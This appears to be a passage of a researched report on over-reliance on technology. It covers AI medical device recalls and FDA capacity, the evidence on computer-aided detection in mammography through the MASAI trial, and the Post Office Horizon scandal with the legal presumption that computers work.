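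The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. The same surgeon, once a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before releasing it. If proven, this would be unusually direct evidence that hype led to weaker testing, but so far it is only an allegation, and a court order kept Reuters from seeing the supporting material. Acclarent denies the claims and says that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused it.

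Recalls give a broader picture of AI devices than individual stories do. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices whose maker had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

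Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices sooner, which resembles Thais's argument about the rewards for exaggeration. The evidence for investor pressure is weak. Large companies may also sell more units and keep better track of faults, either of which would lead to more recalls even if devices weren't launched early.

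*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, weakens the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence but does not remove it. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed when the researchers accounted for other differences between the two groups. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost entirely. Because the two studies cover many of the same devices, they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

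Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, as da Vinci did. The FDA had authorised at least 1,357 AI devices by late 2025, twice as many as by the end of 2022. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that very few had been tested for their effect on patients' health. The paper describes how the 510(k) route can pass gaps in the evidence from one product to the next. A maker shows that its device is equivalent to an older one, which another maker had shown to be equivalent to a still older one, and there may be no rigorous clinical test of any device in the chain. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices commonly cite predecessors that contained no AI.

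The FDA's capacity to examine these products has shrunk. About four years before the Reuters article, it began recruiting more scientists with expertise in AI, and its main unit for such work grew to about 40 people by early 2025. Its scientists tried to "break" the software in a device by testing it in varied clinical situations, and checked whether its performance declined over time. After the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign reached the agency, about 15 of the 40 were laid off or chose to leave, according to current and former staff, and a second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 people. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

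## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2026

Software that looks for cancer on mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, passed a stricter review than da Vinci did. In June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, through premarket approval, which requires a maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, not just similar to an older product. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), R2 hoped that its choice would force rivals to take the same route and eliminate those that could not afford it.

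### How the first systems worked

Only about five in every 1,000 women screened with mammography have breast cancer. A radiologist reads each woman's films, and those whose films look suspicious are recalled for more tests, which for some include a biopsy. Radiologists can miss a cancer because it is faint or because they are tired.

ImageChecker was meant to catch the second kind of miss. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record describes its purpose as minimising "observational oversights". It scanned the film with a laser, searched the digital image for tiny calcium deposits and masses, and marked them on a display. The radiologist was supposed to read the film as usual first, and only then look at the marks and re-examine those spots. The marks were therefore meant only to add suspicions, and a radiologist who already suspected a spot was not supposed to dismiss it because it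 was unmarked.

Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. But Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist."

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) collected 1,083 cancers found by screening, along with the women's previous mammograms where these were available (427 of them). Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of the earlier mammograms had already warranted a recall. The software correctly marked 89 of those 115 (77%). Separately, the study found no significant change in how often 14 radiologists recalled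 women after they got the system (8.3% before, 7.6% after).

These results come from different exercises: in the first, the software marked missed cancers, and in the second, radiologists using the software did not recall more women. Neither shows that those radiologists found more cancers, although together the results seem to suggest that many more could be found without more false alarms. The software marked so many healthy spots that a radiologist whose recall rate stays level must be dismissing nearly all the marks, possibly including those on real cancers.

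The best early evidence from a working clinic came from Timothy Freer's study of 12,860 women at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. According to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, the clinic found 20% more cancers with the software. In such studies, the radiologist records an assessment without the software, then immediately looks again with it. If the second look can only add recalls, the study cannot show the software doing harm. A radiologist who knows a second look is coming may also take less care over the first.

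### Medicare's extra payment

Few clinics used the software in its first three years, and in 2001 it analysed fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. But Congress had passed a law in late 2000 that added $15 to Medicare's payment when software analysed the film, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The fee was $17.14 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). ImageChecker's list price in 1998 was $179,500, so about 10,500 payments at the 2002 rate would cover the machine, before running costs, even if it found no extra cancers.

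By 2003, computer-aided detection was used on about 27% of Medicare's screening mammograms, according to DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*. By 2008 the figure was 74%, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Many private insurers paid more than $20 per examination.

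This timing is better evidence of a cause than any available for surgical robots. The product and the claims about it were much the same in 2000 as in 2003, but the fee was new. Digital mammography later made the software easier to use by removing the need to scan film, but it can't explain the first jump, because in 2003 only 5% of screening mammograms in a large group of American registries were both digital and read with the software.

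Hype may still have influenced Medicare's decision to pay, which followed pressure from Congress. The scientific evidence was mixed, and legislators may have believed claims that had not persuaded clinics to spend their own money. The American College of Radiology warned that a similar bill, on payments for digital mammography, might let "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" determine what was medically appropriate, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The publicity continued after the fee was in place. In 2004 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) issued a press release headed *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*. It rested partly on a retrospective test in which the software had marked 71% of missed cancers.

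### Two studies of ordinary practice

In April 2007, nearly nine years after approval, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the first large study across many ordinary clinics, by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported that the study covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during the study, so Fenton's team could compare their results before and after, and with those of the 36 that never used it.

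At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so more healthy women had false alarms. Biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer were screened with the software, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found hardly changed, but a larger share were ductal carcinoma in situ (37% against 28%), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which are generally less dangerous than invasive cancer. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found, and that using it nationally would add about $550 million a year to the cost of screening.

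Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. He pointed out that it had taken two or three decades of controversy to prove that mammography itself saves lives. Fenton complained that the software had spread so widely "before we are certain of its benefits", as quoted in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

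Defenders of the software had reasonable replies. R2 had updated its program since 2002. The study used scanned film, which digital mammography was replacing, and some of the radiologists were still learning to use the marks. The study had not assigned the software to clinics at random, so something else might have changed when clinics bought it. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) accepted that computer-aided detection had design problems but expected it to become increasingly important.

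Another, more technical objection was that sensitivity is a poor measure here. If a radiologist misses a cancer and it causes no symptoms for more than a year, it is left out of the calculation, so unaided radiologists look better than they are. Software that caught such cancers would get too little credit. However, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women does not have this problem, and it would have risen if the software were catching many cancers that radiologists missed.

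Lehman and colleagues tested several of these replies. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used the software for about four-fifths of the mammograms, and their results were no better with it than without it.

| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
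| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The extra false alarms had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore the marks, but radiologists using the software did not find more cancers. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience was not the explanation.

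Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software. These radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Radiologists might also have used the software more on difficult cases. The safer conclusion is that American insurers were paying over $400 million a year for software with no measurable benefit. In a commentary on the study, Fenton called for Medicare to end its coverage. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, in The Hospitalist, is adapted from that commentary. Medicare stopped paying in 2018, according to UCLA Health.

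The defenders' strongest evidence came from Britain where, as in much of Europe, two people read every screening mammogram. Researchers tested whether one reader with the software could replace the pair. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial that randomised 31,057 women. A Swedish review by Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, gives the results for the 28,204 women whose films were read both ways. One reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

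This suggests the software did help, since a second reader usually finds some cancers that the first misses. All the readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so the software may have helped because experts were using it under trial conditions. The Swedish reviewers thought one trial of moderate quality, with incomplete follow-up, was too little evidence for dropping the second reader.

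### Why laboratory tests looked better

In a laboratory test, or reader study, radiologists interpret a prepared set of films whose outcomes the researchers already know. To get enough cancers without using many thousands of films, they enrich the set with cancer cases. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 Italian radiologists 120 sets of films, 31 of them from women who developed cancer within two years. The cancer rate in the set was 26%, about 50 times the rate in screening.

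A mark is much less likely to indicate cancer in real screening than in a test set enriched with cancers. In the Italian test, the software made 340 marks and caught 16 cancers, or roughly 21 marks per cancer. In real screening it makes about two false marks per woman. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, that is about 400 false marks for each true one, the figure Azavedo and colleagues give. Many true marks will be on cancers the radiologist has already seen. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view of the software, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one cancer that would otherwise have been missed. Few people would keep checking each mark carefully when so many are false.

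Radiologists also took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The Italian software failed to mark 15 or 16 of the cancers, depending on how one reads the paper's counts; Ciatto and colleagues analysed 16. Radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings of these cancers without the software, but in only 31 with it. This is the omission form of automation bias. The study's main result did not reflect this, because the researchers assumed that radiologists would follow the instructions and never drop a suspicion for lack of a mark, and so counted only the cancers gained. Counted this way, correct readings rose from 190 to 248, a gain of 58. Subtracting the 46 lost suspicions would have reduced the gain to 12.

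An American reader study found a smaller effect in the same direction. According to Patient Care Online, radiologists detected 37.4% of the cancers the software did not mark when they read without it, and 30.1% when they read with it. For the cancers it did mark, the software made almost no difference (82.7% and 83.1%). So a program that misses some cancers can make radiologists more likely to miss them too, and an evaluation that only counts correct marks will not show this.

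### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

The newer programs use deep learning, in which a large neural network learns what cancer looks like from many labelled scans. They are more accurate than the first systems, but that doesn't necessarily make radiologists better at noticing the programs' mistakes. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving 27 radiologists wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Mammography*).

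Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
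|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the veterans gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures exaggerate the harm bad advice would do in a clinic, because a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, and users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The study also had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so some of those 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate.

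A pilot study published in July 2026 provided the missing comparison. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that made real errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. However, readers were better at clearing healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged (39%, against 21% without it). The size of the drop in sensitivity is uncertain because the set was small and heavily enriched, but the Italian radiologists had shown the same weakness in 2003.

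### The MASAI trial

Whether this weakness outweighs the benefit of better software depends on how often the software misses a cancer and how radiologists use the software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial measured the combined effect of both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to standard double reading or to reading supported by an AI program, Transpara. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious spots.

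*Augmentation or erosion?* sets out the trial's results, which were published in stages. The first analysis, a safety check on 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. With all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, so 29% more cancers were detected with AI. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly.

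Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. These include cancers missed at screening, whether because the AI gave a low score, the radiologist was less careful because of the AI, or both.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if it was no more than 20% worse, and it passed narrowly because the upper end of the interval, 1.18, was below 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but a headline in the medical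 newspaper AusDoc said that it "cuts interval cancers by 12%".

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, the reverse of the pattern with the first systems in American clinics. Roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from extra cancers found at screening and a third from fewer interval cancers, so its value depends on whether those extra cancers would have caused harm. Most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, treats this as a sign of real benefit, but nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

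The result is strong evidence for replacing many second readings with this software in a screening programme like Sweden's, but much weaker evidence for other products and ways of working. In early 2026 MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The other favourable studies in the European position paper were not randomised. A nationwide study of AI in German screening was observational. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI acted as an independent third reader. The radiologists could not see its results, which protects them from automation bias but does not reduce the number of readings they do. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the study found three readers better than the usual two.

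Transpara has changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads, and the trial did not test that arrangement.

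### Why Sweden could run this test

A single clinic cannot find out on its own whether computer-aided detection software works. If it screens 10,000 women a year, about 50 will have cancer and the clinic might miss eight or ten of them, far too few to tell a good program from a useless one. Fenton's team calculated that a study like theirs would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure a change in sensitivity reliably. A hospital could validate a prediction program locally, but local validation is not much use for detection software, so several institutions have to pool their cases.

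Sweden's screening programme made a randomised trial fairly easy. It invites every woman between 40 and 74, and a typical centre screens more than 20,000 a year. Researchers could randomise women within an existing service, then count the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. But good registries alone were not enough. The United States had them too, but Fenton and Lehman used them only after clinics had bought the software.

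Double reading probably mattered more. It gave researchers a demanding standard for the AI and gave the health service a reason to find out whether the AI met it. Replacing a second radiologist saves scarce labour only if the replacement is safe, so the programme would bear the consequences of a mistake. An American clinic with one reader per film had no second reader to replace. It could collect a fee for adding the software, and a trial could only put that income at risk. The British trial of 2006 and 2007 supports this explanation, because in it a public programme with double reading tested the first generation of software in much the same way.

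Memory of the first wave may have helped as well. The Swedish review of 2012 had found only one study good enough to use, and one of its four authors worked at Lund University in Malmö, which later ran MASAI. In the United States, the physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee explicitly compared AI with the first wave in 2022. UCLA Health reported that they wanted Medicare to pay for AI only if it improved patients' outcomes, not just technical performance "in artificial settings". According to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, American radiologists already felt pressure to adopt and promote AI that was unproven in population-level studies. MASAI's results have since addressed part of that objection, but the trial compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists, while most American women have their mammograms read by only one.

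## The Post Office Horizon system and the legal presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from late 1999, mostly had to add and subtract. When its figures were wrong, the Post Office still treated them as proof that money was missing, and the people who ran the branches could lose their savings, their livelihoods or their freedom.

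Subpostmasters run local post offices, often inside their own shop. Horizon recorded their sales, their customers' bill payments and the cash moving in and out. Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who tried a claim by 555 subpostmasters, traced the system's history in the *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). It began as a joint project of the Post Office, a government department and the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, to pay welfare benefits by card. The partners abandoned the card in 1999, and ICL blamed "greater than expected complexity". The Post Office and ICL then reused the project to automate the branches. Horizon came to handle about six million transactions a day, and Fujitsu called it Europe's largest non-military IT contract.

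### From shortfall to conviction

At the end of each trading period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the subpostmaster had to accept the shortfall before opening for the next period. According to Fraser's main ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), a subpostmaster had to pay a shortfall of less than £150 at once, but could ask to pay a larger one over time. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, and its chief architect, Torstein Godeseth, testified that this was deliberate.

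Subpostmasters could ring a helpline, but the Post Office still treated the sums they challenged as undisputed debts, according to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). Subpostmasters argued that the contract made them liable only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. The Post Office told them they had to make good every loss. Fraser found that it had misstated their liability, and called its letters to one of them "oppressive behaviour".

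Some subpostmasters paid the shortfalls with savings or borrowed money. Others could not pay and signed accounts that hid the shortfalls, which is the crime of false accounting. The Post Office brought the prosecutions itself until about 2015, so it was the creditor, the supposed victim and the prosecutor in the same case.

Every shortfall emerged when someone counted the cash and found less than Horizon had recorded, so the count was in a sense a check on the system's output. The cause might be theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault, but the Post Office assumed dishonesty or carelessness unless the subpostmaster could prove otherwise.

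### How £8,000 became £32,000

The fault that Fraser describes in most detail is named after the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. Some subpostmasters also ran an "outreach" branch for a few hours a week, in a van or a village hall, and sent it cash in barcoded pouches. In October 2015 the Dalmellington subpostmaster tried to transfer £8,000 this way.

1. When Horizon forced a user to log out, it sometimes failed to close a small program that had started at log-on. That program stayed on Horizon's list of unfinished tasks.
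2. The user logged back in and recorded the transfer of a pouch. Horizon then checked the list to see whether the job was complete. Because the old program was still there, Horizon treated the transfer as unfinished.
3. The pouch screen therefore stayed open with the "enter" key still working. Each further press recorded the same £8,000 again and printed another receipt.
4. The user pressed "enter" three more times, and Horizon recorded a transfer of £32,000.

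A branch that has received £8,000 but whose accounts show £32,000 appears to be £24,000 short. Godeseth accepted that this looked exactly as if someone had entered the same pouch several times by mistake.

Fujitsu later found 112 possible occurrences since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. In 108 of these cases, the Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected the duplicate entry at the time. Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster ultimately had to pay because of this fault. Neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had recognised the fault before late 2015. Dalmellington therefore shows how a software fault could create a convincing false shortfall and go undiagnosed for five years, but it does not explain any particular conviction.

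Other faults were handled worse. One caused records from late 2010 to reappear in some branches' accounts a year later, creating a false loss of £9,799.88 at one branch. The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them. The Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the fault returned the following year. An older fault, which could count a transfer of cash within a branch twice, affected the first version of Horizon from 2000 to 2010. In 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that it had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. Fraser found no sign that anyone had told the subpostmasters about it.

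The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate faults that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, stood by the lower figure and based his argument on the system's overall reliability. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon fault.

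Even if Horizon was usually right, it could still have been wrong about a large share of the branches with unexplained shortfalls. Suppose that, in 10,000 monthly accounts, theft causes ten large shortfalls and software faults cause five false ones. The software is then right in 99.95% of the accounts, but a third of the large shortfalls are false. A court trying a subpostmaster for theft needs to know the share of shortfalls that are false. Nobody could calculate it for Horizon, because neither company had kept the necessary records.

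### Remote access

A prosecutor who relied on Horizon's records also had to assume that the entries under a subpostmaster's name came from the branch. The Post Office told the BBC programme *Panorama* that "Neither Post Office nor Fujitsu can edit the transactions as recorded by branches." An internal email released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) shows staff trying to work out what Fujitsu had told them. Fujitsu had said it could add records, which would show in the audit trail, and had implied it could not change or delete any. The email's writer noted that Fujitsu's account was narrower than what the Post Office now believed to be true.

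The full extent of Fujitsu's access to branch accounts came out only in the High Court. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in Horizon's early years, said its staff could put transactions into those accounts. Fujitsu's own witnesses accepted this by the time they testified, and Godeseth confirmed that such an entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Fraser concluded that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. He also found that Fujitsu had kept the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and might not have told the Post Office everything.

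Support staff need some privileged remote access to repair faults, and using it is not a sign of dishonesty. But Fujitsu kept no logs of these privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. Auditors had pointed out the weak controls in 2011. Staff used one of the most powerful roles 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Because Fujitsu recorded so little, nobody can now say how often a remote change altered a branch's balance.

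### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England to prove that certain conditions were met before they could use any statement in a document produced by a computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the two main conditions. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. The computer also had to have been working properly at all relevant times, or any fault had to be one that could not have affected the document.

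The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The Law Gazette reported its conclusion that the section "serves no useful purpose". The Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data, which a certificate about the machine would not reveal. It also argued that compliance was becoming harder as computers grew more complex and people relied on records from machines they did not control, and that the test was often a formality. In the 1993 case *R v Shephard*, for example, the House of Lords had allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills.

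Parliament passed the repeal in 1999 and it took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly at the relevant time, under a common-law presumption they had long applied to mechanical instruments. A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice, if there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it was working.

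Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, and three colleagues criticised the Commission's reasoning in a 2020 article. They argued that large programs always contain faults, and that a fault may have no effect until an unusual sequence of events triggers it. The program can then produce a plausible but wrong figure without any warning. A subpostmaster who had used Horizon successfully for months would have no reason to notice the error. Fraser found that Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to its own faults and that some went undiscovered for years, which supports their argument.

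The barrister Paul Marshall argued, according to Computer Weekly, that the presumption required defendants to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could point to was the shortfall. In 2020 Marshall, Ladkin and others proposed to the Ministry of Justice that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults. Anyone whose disclosure was inadequate would have to prove that the system was reliable.

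The presumption is hard to blame directly for the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Its effect was probably indirect, because prosecutors could present Horizon's figures without first calling a witness to show that the system worked.

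Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. Fujitsu could have supplied a certificate, and one of its engineers did testify for the prosecution at the 2010 trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra. But requiring someone to vouch for Horizon in every case would have given the defence a person to question about known faults.

### What defendants could not see

To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. Subpostmasters could print their transaction logs on till rolls, but only for the previous 42 days (later 60). Many faults originated in central systems that they could not examine.

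Fujitsu had two much better sources: the audit data, which recorded every key pressed in a branch, and its own fault records. Engineers opened a file on each problem they investigated and entered recurring ones in a "known error log". The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this, but as far as the Court of Appeal knew, it had not disclosed any fault records in the 42 prosecutions before the court.

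Some defendants asked for the audit data. Fujitsu charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and Fraser saw signs that the charge had sometimes discouraged requests. He did not accept the cost as an excuse for not consulting the best evidence when someone's livelihood was at stake. The Post Office argued that a management database called Credence was good enough, but Credence did not show keystrokes and had sometimes been wrong.

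This put defendants in a circular position, because they needed evidence to cast doubt on Horizon, but without such evidence it was hard to persuade anyone that Fujitsu's records were relevant. The records also made Horizon look more reliable than it was. Fraser found that Fujitsu had closed some cases as user error even though engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had witnessed the problem and ruled out user error.

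### The judgments, the 2024 Act and the inquiry

The Post Office settled the group claim in December 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Fraser gave judgment a few days later in *Bates v Post Office*, named after the lead claimant, Alan Bates. He found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that the online version that replaced it in 2010 was slightly better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. The experts agreed that the version in use since 2017 was relatively robust. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

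In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It upheld the other three because Horizon's data had not been essential to them. The judges ruled that in the 39 cases the failures of investigation and disclosure were so bad that the prosecutions were an "affront to the conscience of the court" (quoted in the New Law Journal). They said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by presenting Horizon as reliable and refusing to consider any suggestion that it was not.

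Individual appeals would have taken years, so Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions together through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under the Act. Because Parliament did not examine each case, the Act may have cleared a few people who did steal. Parliament accepted that risk to clear the innocent quickly.

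Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report, on the human cost and on compensation, in July 2025. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* gives his main figures. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted across the United Kingdom. Williams saw "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides, and 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office. City AM reports that about 236 people went to prison. Williams also found that some senior Post Office employees knew the first version of Horizon was capable of error. As of December 2025, a more substantial report was still to come, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025).

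By 31 January 2026 the compensation schemes had paid claimants about £1.44 billion, The Justice Gap reports. Another 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing. By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of the 53 people of interest under caution. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that this date would slip without more staff (Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*).

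### Reform since the 2025 call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs, fraud detectors and AI. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, because the ministry worried that a wider rule could burden the huge number of cases that involve some digital material. This boundary is debatable, since software also helps produce a breathalyser reading.

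Members of the House of Lords have tried to change the law sooner. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* records an amendment by Baroness Kidron to overturn the presumption in civil and criminal cases. In February 2026 the Lords considered another amendment, to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, it would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal trials. One supporter called section 69 a "vital protection" and asked the minister what had come of the call for evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

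The government appears to prefer a change in court procedure. On 10 March 2026 Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, told the Lords that he had met the minister and thought she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules (Parallel Parliament). New rules could make prosecutors disclose a system's known faults early, which would have removed the subpostmasters' worst obstacle. But Arbuthnot said that a procedural change would leave the "absurdity" of presumed reliability in place, and he asked the minister to follow it up in the rules for civil cases too (Parallel Parliament). The civil rules matter because the Post Office also pursued subpostmasters for debts in the civil courts.

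### Confidence in computers or self-protection?

Hype explains little of this. For years the Post Office claimed more for Horizon than the evidence supported, but subpostmasters had to use the system whether or not they believed those claims. By 2015 Horizon was an old product that nobody found exciting. When the Post Office publicly denied in August of that year that there was any evidence of computer faults causing money to go missing at the branches featured on *Panorama*, it was defending its past conduct rather than promoting a new technology.

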